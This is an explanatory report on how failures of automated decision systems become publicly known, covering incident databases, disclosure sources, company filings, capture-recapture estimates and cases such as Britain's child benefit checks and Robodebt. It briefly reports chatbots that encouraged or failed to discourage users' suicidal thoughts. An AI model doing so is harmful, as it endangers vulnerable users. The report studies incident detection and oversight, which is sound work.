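# How AI deployment failures get detected where independent press, courts and auditors are weak

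## What has to happen before an AI failure becomes known

Public agencies and companies use automated systems to make or prepare decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit, whose loan application goes to a human reviewer, or whose face matches a photograph on a police list. Some of these systems use machine learning, which finds patterns in data, and others apply fixed rules or compare one register with another. An error in either kind reaches people in much the same form, as a decision without an explanation. When such a system harms somebody, the public finds out only if someone notices the harm, connects it to the system and makes it known. That work falls mainly to victims, journalists, courts, whistleblowers and auditors, and in many countries some of them cannot do it.

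Suppose a family's child benefit stops because a risk-scoring program at the benefits office gave their file a high fraud score. The parents have done nothing wrong, but they moved house three times in two years, and frequent moves were common among past fraud cases. They get a letter with a date and a reference number. The clerk at the counter can see a status code but not where it came from, and nobody outside the office knows that a program was involved.

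This is an AI incident, meaning an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm. The provider is the organisation that developed the program or supplied it to the benefits office. The deployer is the benefits office, because it uses the program on people. A ministry that writes its own software is both. The parents are wrongly flagged people, or false positives in statistical terms. A detection channel is any route by which their case might become known, such as a newspaper story, a lawsuit, a whistleblower, an audit or technical monitoring.

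Noticing a failure, proving it and publishing it are separate tasks, and different people may do them. When a family's payment is stopped, the mother notices on the day the money fails to arrive, but she knows only that a payment is missing. To prove a failure, somebody needs to know that a score triggered the stop and that the family was entitled to the money. Entitlement is the ground truth here, the correct answer about a case, which somebody has to establish independently of the system. The office may know both facts and not disclose them. Publication depends on a disclosure source, the party that first makes an incident public. This could be a reporter who needed an insider's documents to publish the story.

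### Six filters

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and its entry in a public incident database, a collection of AI incidents drawn mostly from news reports. The paper does not assign an institution to each filter. It also lists harms that are unlikely to reach a database, without specifying which filter would stop each one, but for most of them the filter is obvious.

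First, somebody has to be able to notice the harm. Slow, subtle and diffuse harms are likely to be missed. Recipients easily notice when a payment stops altogether, but they may not notice when a faulty formula sets it four per cent too low, because each of them sees one plausible figure. Advice centres and welfare charities help because they see many cases side by side.

Then somebody has to recognise the harm as a failure of an AI system, which Mengesha and colleagues call attribution. The family in the example will probably blame the clerk. A court that can order the office to hand over its files would help, and so would an auditor with access to the program. In transport, accident investigators do this work. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) cites the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Regulators investigated and published their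 findings, and a later study identified 24 separate sources of risk from the public reports. Most entries in the AI Incident Database, one of the largest public collections, have no such reports. The lack of such reports matters most for biased decisions, because a single biased refusal looks like any other refusal. Mengesha and colleagues give bias cases that reach the courts only a moderate chance of inclusion.

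An AI failure can become known only if a record of it exists and survives. If an office overwrites its fraud scores every month, the evidence in a family's case lasts about four weeks. Auditors, archivists and complaints offices can help create or preserve records, and laws can require agencies to keep their files. Harms to people who deal with no institution that keeps records go undetected.

The record also has to reach someone who will report it. Disclosure is the filter that depends most on the press, whistleblowers and courts that sit in public. Deployers have reasons to stay silent, and in terrorism cases the state may suppress the story on national security grounds. The law seldom requires disclosure. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found duties to report AI incidents only in the European Union and California, with New York to follow in 2027, and none of these regimes requires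 anyone to publish the reports. Organisations rarely volunteer an account even after a story has broken. The AI Incident Database began to tag official responses in 2023, and Richards and colleagues found such a response for only 5.8% of new incidents.

The two remaining filters concern the databases. Somebody has to pick up the published report, which is less likely when it appears in a regional newspaper in a language that few contributors read. The report also has to fit the database's scope. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor that counts an event as an incident only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm, directly or indirectly. It lists events that could plausibly have led to harm separately, as hazards. Both databases are built around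 events, so they are poorly suited to gradual harms such as ten years of slightly unfair credit scores, which have no specific date or headline.

A family can get justice even if its case never passes these last two filters. A local paper might print the story and the minister might restore the payment without any researcher abroad hearing of it. The database filters matter to people who want to compare countries or learn which kinds of AI system fail.

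Mengesha and colleagues describe a harm that would probably never become known. In a country where English is not the main language, a credit-scoring model penalises residents of certain postcodes. No single borrower can afford to pursue the matter, and no journalist takes it up. Eventually the lender replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. Their examples at the other extreme are a fatal collision involving an autonomous vehicle, which a regulator investigates, and an American chatbot whose shocking output spreads online until the company has to comment.

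### What the filters do to the numbers

Mengesha and colleagues write that the biases at the various stages "compound multiplicatively". To illustrate with invented pass rates, suppose 1,000 AI incidents occur in each of two countries. In the first, each of the six stages lets through 70% of the incidents that reach it, so about 118 become known. In the second, courts, auditors and the press are weak, so attribution, recording and disclosure let through only 30% each. The other three stages still let through 70%, and about 9 incidents become known.

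| | All six filters at 70% | Three filters at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that occur | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Made public (four filters passed) | 240 | 19 |
| In the database (six filters passed) | 118 | 9 |

In the first country, 0.7⁶, or about 12%, of failures reach the database. In the second, the share is 0.7³ × 0.3³, a little over 0.9%. The harm is identical but the counts differ by a factor of almost 13, so a reader who took the database at face value would conclude that the second country had much safer systems. Because the rates multiply, bringing one of the second country's three weak filters back up to 70% would raise its share only to about 2%.

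Multiplying the rates gives an exact result as long as each rate refers to the incidents that passed the previous filter. But a single average rate hides the differences between kinds of harm. If 500 conspicuous incidents pass each of six filters 90% of the time, and 500 inconspicuous ones pass each filter 40% of the time, about 266 of the conspicuous incidents and 2 of the others reach the database. Anyone studying it would learn much more about failures like viral chatbot answers than about those involving postcodes.

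Nobody knows the real pass rates, because nobody has a full list of the incidents that occurred. For one kind of harm, however, Mengesha and colleagues compared the recorded cases with an independent estimate. They looked at conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. For 2024, the AI Incident Database held two matching incidents, both suicides, while the estimate was roughly 2.4 million conversations. The two figures count different things, since a conversation with a poor reply is a much smaller event than a death. The estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. It relied mainly on statistics that OpenAI, the provider of ChatGPT, had published about its users and its models' replies, which newspapers could not have supplied.

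Counts can also mislead in the other direction, because they rise when more people use a system or when editors become more interested in AI, even if each use is no more dangerous than before. The same study estimated that the number of harmful replies rose by a factor of about 1.7 between 2024 and 2025 while the number of relevant conversations tripled, so the risk per conversation fell.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

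Most of the institutions in the funnel start work after somebody complains. Political scientists call this "fire alarm" oversight. The term comes from McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, which argued that the United States Congress, which seemed to supervise federal agencies very little, had chosen a less demanding method. Legislators set up rules and procedures through which other people can raise a complaint, and they step in when one arrives. In "police patrol" oversight, by contrast, legislators examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative and look for trouble. The Federalist Society's *Oversight or Abdication* lists whistleblowers, interest groups and constituents as the people who pull the alarm, and says Congress saves the time and energy of policing every agency continuously. Fire alarms also leave the searching to people who have a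 stake in the result, whereas patrols spend some of their effort on offices where nothing is wrong.

Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on affected people to complain, works well when those people can tell that something has happened to them, have somewhere to complain, and can expect an answer from a body with power over the agency. A family that knows its benefit has stopped but does not know about the score behind the decision only partly meets the first condition. Where courts are slow or obedient to the government and newspapers are afraid, the other conditions fail too. Some harms go unreported even in countries with excellent institutions because the victims never learn of them. For example, a man whose application a program ranked last does not know that a different program would have shortlisted him.

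Most technical monitoring looks for failures directly, without waiting for a victim to understand what happened. An analyst can check a system's results for signs of error every month, or an outsider can send the system test cases and compare the answers. This is the main reason to hope that monitoring could do some of the work of missing institutions. Some tools instead help people notice failures that victims have already reported, such as a program that sorts complaint letters by subject.

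The funnel also suggests that monitoring may fail to make incidents public if deployers rarely disclose them. Monitoring affects detection, attribution and recording. Suppose a deployer monitors its own system so well that each of those three filters passes 90% of incidents, but it discloses only 5% of the incidents it records. Of 1,000 incidents, the deployer would have records of 729. About 36 would become public and, with the last two filters still at 70% each, about 18 would reach the database.

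### How to tell where the channels are weak

A weak-channel setting is a country or sector where the press, courts and auditors cannot reliably expose failures by those in power. No published index measures exactly that, but three each come reasonably close for one of these institutions.

The World Press Freedom Index, published by Reporters Without Borders (RSF), rates 180 countries and territories on economic, legal, security, political and social conditions for journalism. The average score in the latest edition is the lowest in the index's 25 years, and more than half of all countries now fall into its two worst categories, "difficult" and "very serious" (RSF, 2026). Under 1% of the world's population lives in a country where RSF rates press freedom as "good", down from 20% in 2002, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Reporters without borders* (2026). The legal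 indicator fell furthest this year. It bears closely on whether AI failures are disclosed, because a reporter with a leaked file on a government algorithm needs to know whether publishing it is a crime.

The World Justice Project, a research organisation in Washington, covers the courts in its Rule of Law Index, which scores 143 countries on eight dimensions, including civil justice, criminal justice and constraints on government powers. The 2025 edition drew on answers from more than 215,000 members of the public and over 4,100 lawyers and scholars (World Justice Project, 2025). In the newest edition, published on 21 October 2026, scores fell in 62% of countries and rose in 38%, the ninth year in a row in which declines were more common (World Justice Project, *Global Press Release 2026*, 2026). The separate dimensions are more useful here than the overall rank, because some, such as constraints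 on government powers, have much more to do with exposing a ministry's mistakes than others, such as order and security. New Zealand ranks fourth on constraints on government powers and nineteenth on order and security, but seventh overall (LawFuel, *New Zealand Slips in Global Rule of Law Rankings*, 2026).

The strength of auditors is harder to compare across countries. The International Budget Partnership's *Open Budget Survey 2025* scores budget oversight out of 100 in 82 countries, including 85 for Ukraine and 39 for Côte d'Ivoire, but the score combines the legislature with the national audit office. A country with a strong auditor can therefore score lower because its legislature is weak. The Philippines scores 68 for oversight, which the newspaper BusinessWorld breaks down into 58 for the legislature and 89 for audit. allAfrica also reports a wide gap between the two in Rwanda, which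 scores 61. Auditors' independence is also under some pressure. *Unleashing the Potential of Public Audits*, published in the journal of INTOSAI, the international body of national audit offices, records a fall from 69 to 63 in the average score for how independently countries appoint the head of the audit office, across 120 countries in two earlier rounds of the survey.

A country can do well on one index and badly on another. Vietnam scored 82 for budget oversight in the 2023 survey, against a world average of 62, according to the government's own news site (Báo Chính phủ, *Viet Nam jumps 11 steps in budget transparency*, 2024). But the World Justice Project (2025) ranked it 103rd of 143 countries on constraints on government powers. The United States ranked 27th for rule of law (World Justice Project, 2025) and 64th for press freedom in 2026 (Global Investigative Journalism Network, 2026).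 These comparisons are rough, since the editions and the sets of countries differ, but they are enough to rule out a single list of "weak" countries. It makes more sense to ask which filter is likely to fail in a given place.

The indices also don't measure oversight of algorithms. An audit office that checks the national accounts well may employ nobody who can examine a risk score, and a country with a free press may have no reporter within 200 kilometres of the benefits office. National scores also average over sectors. Policing, border control and intelligence agencies often keep their records secret even in countries with excellent courts and newspapers, and a private lender in a lightly regulated market may face no auditor at all. A traveller wrongly stopped because of a watch-list program in a top-ranked country may have less chance of learning why than a benefit claimant in a mid-ranked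 one.

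## Who first reveals AI incidents, according to the databases

Researchers who want to know who reveals AI failures usually start with incident databases, because these are the largest collections of publicly known failures. Their findings depend on which incidents passed all six filters, and therefore on how each database collects its reports.

### How the databases collect reports

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers. Anyone can submit a report through a web form, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with a known one. Mengesha and colleagues report that by mid-2026 the database held 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most submissions are news articles, with some academic papers, court filings and social media posts. Most contributors submit what they happen to read, though a few search for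 cases using keyword alerts or machine translation. Richards and colleagues found that a handful of people had each submitted hundreds of reports, while most had submitted only one. The most active contributors were current or former editors of the database.

The OECD monitor relies mostly on software to collect and sort reports. A news-tracking service supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. By mid-2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The software links articles only within a rolling four-day window, so a story that returns to the news a month later may count as a second incident. The monitor also includes some trend pieces and general warnings. For their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues also searched the monitor for American cases from 2024 and 2025.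 They found 85 records, but after they removed duplicates and general articles, four individual cases remained.

The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository also takes submissions from the public for editors to review. It includes controversies as well as harms. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent count that includes AIAAIC. It merges all three collections, removes duplicates and reports 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872 of these, and the other 6,129 came only from the OECD monitor.

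None of these figures counts the people harmed. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, use the Dutch childcare benefits scandal to explain why. The tax authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the faulty component came into use. It is also unclear when the harm ended, since some of the children went into foster care. Editors can count the scandal as one incident or count each family's case separately, and the total changes enormously depending on which they choose.

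### Who disclosed 202 privacy and ethics incidents

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed count of disclosure sources. It covers 202 reports from 2023 and 2024, screened from those that AIAAC had labelled as privacy or ethical issues. Two researchers read the reports independently, recorded who had first revealed each incident to the public, and met weekly to settle disagreements.

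| Disclosure source | Incidents | Share of 202 |
|---|---|---|
| Victims and the general public | 76 | 38% |
| News media | 49 | 24% |
| Police, courts, regulators and other authorities | 46 | 23% |
| Researchers and fact-checkers | 22 | 11% |
| Providers | 6 | 3% |
| Deployers | 4 | 2% |
| Whistleblowers | 3 | 1% |
| Organisations holding large datasets | 3 | 1% |
| Ethical hackers | 2 | 1% |
| Not stated | 14 | 7% |

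The rows add up to 225 because an incident can have several sources, for instance when a victim and a newspaper reveal it together. The 188 incidents with a known source have 211 sources in total, so at most 23 of them had more than one.

Victims and the public form the largest single category, partly because the other categories are divided more finely. The media, the authorities and researchers are all outside investigators, and at least one of them was a source for 108 incidents, or 53%. The victims and public category also includes bystanders, such as people who came across fake content on a social media platform.

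The 38% figure probably overstates how much victims can reveal about scoring systems, because in 78 of the 202 incidents somebody had used AI to create fake content or intimate images, or to impersonate a real person. A woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself online knows at once that something is wrong and can guess how it was made, but a parent whose benefit payment stops cannot tell that a scoring system caused it.

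When a government body was the responsible user, the order changed, and outside investigators were the main disclosure source, with 13 incidents. When a private deployer was responsible, victims and the public came first, with 19. These numbers are small, and the outside investigator category combines newspapers, authorities and researchers. The difference still makes sense. In one case, a regional police office covertly tested analytics software on real citizens' data, and those citizens had no way of noticing. If the pattern holds more widely, detecting the state's own failures depends most on the institutions that weak-channel settings lack.

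The table does not reliably show how much auditors or insiders contribute. Audit offices have no category of their own and would presumably be counted as authorities. When a whistleblower gives documents to a reporter and stays anonymous, the incident may well be recorded as a media disclosure.

The sample also has two other limitations. Only 90 of the 202 incidents (45%) led to concrete harm, because the researchers also included systems that were under official investigation or had caused public concern. AIAAIC's labels also miss many relevant cases. Hadan and colleagues checked 20 random reports without either label and found that 12 fitted their definitions. If that rate held for all 412 unlabelled reports in their original download, the study left out roughly 250 relevant ones. They judged that the extra cases showed the same patterns as the sample, but 12 reports are weak evidence for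 that.

### How often companies report their own incidents

Providers and deployers rarely revealed the incidents in the table above. Allmendinger and colleagues examined the same question where companies have a legal duty to disclose. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the country's financial markets regulator, must disclose their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Misleading statements in their SEC filings can bring legal liability.

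Of the 9,001 incidents in the merged collection, 2,230 involved a company that files with the SEC. For 1,901 of them, the company had filings from both before and after the incident. A language model sorted the incidents and the filings' passages about AI into 24 types of risk, and its labels closely matched a human coder's on samples of both. The researchers then checked whether the company had mentioned the relevant type of risk before the incident and whether it mentioned it in its next filing.

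For half of the incidents (950), the company did not mention the relevant type of risk before or after the incident. For another 845, it mentioned the type both before and after, usually in unchanged or still general wording. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases (1.7%).

In December 2018, for example, a machine at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon's annual reports from before and after the accident mention no harm from AI. This omission may not have broken any rule, because an accident can be serious for the workers but too small to affect the value of a company as large as Amazon.

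The matching shows whether a company warned investors about a kind of harm and whether it acknowledged a particular incident to them. A company that did not tell investors may still have published a blog post, answered a reporter or informed a safety regulator. The matching also does not show who disclosed an incident first, because a company that described an accident in a filing three months after the newspapers did would still count among the 33.

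The coverage is also narrow, with Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounting for 76% of the matched incidents. Government agencies and private companies such as OpenAI do not file with the SEC. Companies that had only deployed a system had warned of the relevant risk in 24% of their incidents, compared with 58% for companies that had only provided one. Banks, shops and hospitals that buy their AI are deployers of this kind, so their filings are an especially poor guide to what goes wrong.

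The official responses in the AI Incident Database are a third indication of company openness, but even their small number overstates it. Richards and colleagues read the 163 reports that editors had tagged as responses and found that 97% did not meet the database's own definition. Many recorded the reactions of victims or legislators, and others quoted a company that had answered a journalist's question. Very few were statements that a provider or deployer had volunteered.

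All three studies therefore suggest that companies are seldom the first to reveal an incident, but the studies cover only incidents that became public. If a bank discovers a fault in its credit model, compensates the customers and tells nobody else, the case appears in none of these percentages. The percentages therefore don't measure how often companies find their own failures.

### Why news-based records overstate the role of news

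Every incident in the OECD monitor comes from a news article, so 100% of its incidents have appeared in the press, regardless of how much the press contributed to finding them. The same circularity affects the other two databases to a lesser degree, because they also accept some court filings, research papers and posts.

Recording who first revealed each incident, as Hadan and colleagues did, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose reporters and audit offices each reveal 100 AI failures in a year. Newspapers cover all of the reporters' findings but only 20 of the auditors', because the rest appear deep in an annual report. A database built from news would hold 120 incidents, and reporters would account for 83% of them, even though the two groups revealed equally many.

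The circularity also hides journalists' work in spreading and checking what others found, which the 24% for news media leaves out. Many of the 76 incidents that victims or the public revealed probably reached AIAAIC through a news story about the complaint. Without a reporter, the complaint might have stayed on a social media page with few followers.

What newsrooms choose to cover differs between countries. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared English-language coverage of AI risks in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Outlets in India and Israel devoted a substantially smaller share of their articles to socioeconomic and environmental risks than outlets in the other four countries did. A database drawn from Indian newspapers would therefore contain fewer such incidents than one drawn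 from British newspapers, even if the same failures had occurred in both countries.

Richards and colleagues describe further distortions in the AI Incident Database. News coverage favours surprising or controversial events, and some groups of victims get more of it than others. Contributors then submit only a very small fraction of what the media report, almost all of it in English. The interests of a few people can shape what the database seems to show. Seven of its incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. This could mean that the product fails often, or that the small team of editors who submitted many of the reports was looking for them. The number of articles filed under an incident is also a poor measure of public attention. One prolific contributor told the researchers that the search for more articles ended when new ones added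 nothing interesting or when time ran out.

Some uses of the data avoid this problem. The OECD working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks which of them gain or lose coverage relative to the others. News articles are the right source for studying coverage, but a poor one for measuring how much newspapers contribute compared with auditors, because they leave out audit findings that the press did not report.

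### What Africa's share of the records can prove

If the databases depend on news and volunteers, they should contain few incidents from countries with fewer contributors and fewer reporters on the subject. Africa looks like an example. It has more than 1.5 billion people, a little under a fifth of the world's population. From February 2020 to July 2026, African countries accounted on average for about 1.3% of the incidents in the OECD monitor and about 4.2% of those in the AI Incident Database (Iradukunda, 2026, *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*). At the databases' mid-2026 sizes, those shares would be about 120 and 60 incidents.

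Iradukunda's explanation, on the AI Incident Database's own blog, is that few organisations in Africa monitor AI harms, so many harms probably never become public. Iradukunda does not blame the databases, and notes that the editors scan African news outlets and fact-checking services. Most of the African incidents on record involve deepfakes, scams and other harms that spread through information. These are easier to discover than diffuse harms or harms inside institutions that outsiders rarely see.

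This is plausible, but the two percentages cannot establish it. A region can have few recorded incidents because few get reported or because people there use AI less, and population figures cannot distinguish between the two. The comparison needs a figure for how often AI systems are used in each region in ways that could cause harm.

If AI caused harm equally often per use everywhere, and Africa accounted for 5% of the world's AI use, there would be 5 African incidents for every 95 elsewhere. The OECD monitor has 1.3 for every 98.7, so an African incident would be about a quarter as likely to enter it as an incident elsewhere. The table repeats the calculation for other invented shares of use. A value of 1 would mean that incidents in Africa and elsewhere were equally likely to be recorded.

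| Africa's share of world AI use (invented) | Relative chance of entering the OECD monitor | Relative chance of entering the AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.65 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.12 | 0.39 |

If the figure were 10%, both databases would miss African incidents disproportionately. If it were 2%, the AI Incident Database would contain more of them than expected. The conclusion depends on the actual figure, which neither percentage provides. The assumption of equal harm per use may also be wrong. For example, some AI systems are less safe in languages with little training text, including many African languages.

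For harms from systems that score people, exposure is the number of decisions the system influences, which deployers seldom publish. The number of people who use chatbots would also be a poor measure, because a benefits office may have only 30 staff using a program that scores two million families.

Africa's share of incidents is about three times as high in one database as in the other. Whatever the level of AI use in Africa, it is the same for both databases, so the difference must come from how they define, find or count incidents. At least one of them therefore gives a misleading picture of how incidents are distributed across the world.

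### Estimating what two lists both miss

Researchers can sometimes estimate how much is missing from two incomplete lists by measuring how much the lists overlap. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. A biologist catches and marks some fish in a lake, releases them, and later catches a second batch. If 40% of the second batch carry a mark, the first catch probably contained about 40% of the lake's fish. Epidemiologists use the same method on overlapping patient registers.

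For incidents, let N be the unknown total, n₁ and n₂ the lengths of the two lists, and m the number of incidents on both. If the lists are independent, the share of the second list that also appears on the first (m / n₂) should be about the same as the share of all incidents that appear on the first (n₁ / N). Rearranging gives:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

In an invented example, two lists of 200 and 150 incidents share 60, so the estimated total is 200 × 150 / 60 = 500 incidents. Together the lists contain 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different incidents, so about 210 are missing from both. Chance alone gives that total a standard error of about 40, or a 95% range of roughly 420 to 580.

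The formula assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Lists that draw on the same newspapers break this assumption. Suppose that 500 incidents occurred and the big newspapers covered 200 of them. The first list contains 160 of those 200 and 40 of the other 300. The second contains 120 and 30. The lists are still 200 and 150 long, but we would now expect them to share about 100 incidents, 96 of them from the big newspapers. The formula then gives a total of 200 × 150 / 100 = 300 incidents, which implies that only 50 are missing from both lists, when the true number is 250.

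An analyst who knows which incidents the big newspapers covered can correct this by making two separate estimates. The formula gives 160 × 120 / 96 = 200 for the covered incidents and 40 × 30 / 4 = 300 for the others, which add up to the true 500. In practice, the second estimate would be unreliable because it depends on an overlap of only four incidents.

Missed matches push the estimate the other way. If the two invented lists share 60 incidents but the analyst recognises only 40 of them, because the titles differ or one list has the wrong date, the estimate rises from 500 to 750. When Allmendinger and colleagues merged the databases, they told their language model to keep records separate when in doubt. That was sensible for their purpose, since a wrong merger erases an incident, but it would inflate the total in a capture-recapture study.

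Mengesha and colleagues cite an epidemiological paper on capture-recapture but do not apply the method to AI incidents. Their merged collection has 2,872 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and 6,129 that only the OECD monitor recorded. The method also requires the number of those 2,872 incidents that the OECD monitor recorded, which is missing. If that number were 1,000, to take a made-up figure, the OECD's list would have 7,129 incidents, and the estimated total would be 2,872 × 7,129 / 1,000, or about 20,500. Some 11,500 incidents would then be missing from all three databases. Even with the real figure, the estimate would probably be too low, because Mengesha and colleagues think it likely that the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor share many of their sources.

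An incident database would be better paired with a list that isn't drawn from news reports. Paeth and colleagues mention a Database of AI Litigation, and an ombudsman's complaints or an audit office's findings could also work. Newspapers report on court cases too, so some dependence between the lists would remain.

The method is least reliable in countries with a frightened press and slow courts, where it would be most useful. In such a country, one list might have 10 incidents and the other 8. The estimate is 80 if the lists share one incident and 40 if they share two, and if they share none, the formula gives no answer.

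The estimate leaves out incidents that no outlet would ever cover, however much data is collected. If 1,000 such incidents were added to the first example, where the lists had 200 and 150 incidents and shared 60, none would appear on either list. Those three numbers would stay the same and the estimate would still be 500, although 1,500 incidents had occurred. If no newspaper in a country dares to write about the police's face recognition system, the cases in which it wrongly flags someone are left out in this way.

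## How failures were exposed where press, courts and auditors work

Exposing a failure usually takes several people, each holding part of the evidence, though an incident database may name whoever published it first. Five failures of public agencies show how people combined that evidence. In 2025 Britain's tax authority stopped child benefit for thousands of families because travel records wrongly suggested they had emigrated. Australia's Robodebt scheme billed welfare recipients for debts that many of them did not owe. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud, and Michigan's unemployment agency wrongly accused jobless workers of fraud through a system called MiDAS. Rotterdam ranked welfare recipients by their estimated risk of fraud.

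Only the Rotterdam model and one part of the Dutch system used machine learning. The other systems compared records or applied fixed rules. All five agencies worked in countries with a free press, independent courts and public auditors.

In the table, "public proof" is the point when a court, official inquiry, auditor or published test established a fault in the whole system rather than in one person's case.

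| Case | Who noticed first | Who connected the cases | What brought out the evidence | First harm to public proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British child benefit checks | Parents whose payments stopped | The Detail and the Guardian, with local MPs | Parliamentary questions, freedom of information requests, a national audit | August 2025 to June 2026, about 10 months |
| Robodebt, Australia | Welfare recipients with debt notices | Online campaigners, reporters, legal aid lawyers | A federal court case, later a royal commission | 2015 to 2019, about 4 years |
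| Dutch childcare benefits | Parents who lost their benefit | A lawyer, the ombudsman, two MPs, two newsrooms | Parliamentary questions and a parliamentary inquiry | 2014 to 2020, about 6 years |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Workers accused of fraud | Lawyers and legal clinics | Lawsuits and a review by the state | 2013 to 2016, about 3 years |
| Rotterdam's welfare fraud model | The city's audit office | The audit office, later Lighthouse Reports and Wired | Audit powers, then freedom of information requests | 2017 to 2021 (audit) or 2023 (published test), 4 to 6 years |

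### Britain's child benefit checks

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. With some exceptions, parents qualify only while they live in the United Kingdom. HMRC may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so a family that emigrates without telling it can keep receiving payments for years. The fullest account of HMRC's response is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament.

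HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, the interior ministry, which compared them with airline records and returned the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. This data matching used no machine learning, and HMRC told the auditors that its staff made every decision to suspend a payment. The OECD's *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025) still classes the case as an AI incident, on the grounds that the analysis was "likely involving AI".

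The records, which had known gaps, consisted mainly of passenger details that airlines send before departure, so they included people who booked a flight and never boarded it. Britain does not collect border control data on people leaving the country, and the Home Office's data-sharing systems held none on people arriving. The Home Office warned HMRC that the records could not establish where anyone lived.

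HMRC therefore began with a pilot, from March to December 2024, on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches. Officials removed 79 for reasons such as a claimant's death. Experienced staff then looked up the remaining 4,183 in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and tax, and dropped another 527 who evidently still had a job in Britain. HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656 and suspended their payments at once. It eventually confirmed that 2,245 were ineligible, or 54% of the 4,183 matches staff had looked up. The remaining 1,411 were entitled to the suspended payments.

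When HMRC expanded the checks in August 2025, the experienced staff were not yet available. HMRC used temporary workers instead, judged the PAYE check too difficult for them, and moved it to the end of the process, after the payment had stopped. Staff decided this at a workshop in May 2025, without a formal risk assessment. For travel to most European countries, they also lengthened the form to 14 pages and 73 questions. The Home Office's search now went back five years instead of 12 months. Nobody at HMRC had planned this change, and HMRC noticed it only after the rollout had begun.

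By October HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments in all of them. By April 2026 it had confirmed 38% of these claimants as ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot. HMRC attributes the fall to its later decision to let families confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in Britain. The longer search period may also have contributed. The missing PAYE check does not explain the fall, because both percentages include the people whom the check eventually cleared. Without that check at the start, however, 5,327 families whom PAYE records could have cleared lost their payments first.

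### How the families' cases came together

*HMRC crackdown wrongly targets Northern Irish families using Dublin Airport* (The Detail, 2025) describes one of the families, that of a Belfast woman it calls Maria. HMRC wrote to her that she had left for Italy on 19 May and that it had no record of her return. She had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, and nobody checks passports at the land border between the Republic of Ireland and Northern Ireland. She was in full-time work, and her son, whose benefit HMRC had stopped, had not gone on the trip.

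The letter made it unusually easy for Maria to recognise the error, because HMRC told her which journey had counted against her, and she knew how it had ended. Other families had similar letters, and some went to their MP. Dáire Hughes, who represents a border constituency, took up 14 cases. The BBC's *'Flawed' HMRC system stops hundreds of child benefit payments* reported that HMRC had written to 346 claimants in Northern Ireland by 17 October. On 26 October, The Irish Times' *Northern Irish parents have child support payments frozen in error* (2025) credited the discovery to The Detail, a small investigative news site in Belfast.

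The problem looked regional until parents in England came forward. The Dublin route explained the Belfast cases, and HMRC's press office had told The Detail that it had identified no wider issues. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes a Tesco employee who flew from Heathrow to Vienna for five days in 2023 and landed back at Heathrow. Another father flew from London to France and returned by ferry. A woman lost her benefit over a trip to Norway that she never made because the wedding she was due to attend was cancelled. Tina Pearson, a single mother in Yorkshire with no passport, learned that she had supposedly moved to Spain.

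These cases had at least four causes. The records left out journeys across the Irish border and by sea, they treated bookings as departures, and some records seem to have belonged to other people. Each family could detect only the fault that had affected it, but The Detail and the Guardian, working together, could compare cases and rule out the explanation that had fitted the first few. Within days of the Belfast story, HMRC acknowledged writing to more than 23,000 families across the country.

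Sources disagree about who deserves credit for stopping the suspensions. In *Child Benefit*, a written answer to Parliament, the Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026) said that HMRC became aware of the problem in mid-October and acted swiftly. The National Audit Office also dates HMRC's awareness to mid-October, when more claimants were calling and MPs had begun to raise cases. The Detail maintains that HMRC changed nothing until the two newsrooms published. Both accounts may be true. HMRC opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week, although by its own account it already knew of the problem. It stopped opening them at the end of the month, when the story was national news.

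HMRC had its own warning sign. The share of affected claimants who telephoned had been rising since early October, and a statistical alarm might have detected the rise. But HMRC had no targets for how claimants fared, and the number of formal complaints about Child Benefit did not rise. People whose payments stop evidently call the helpline before they write a complaint.

### How the documents came out

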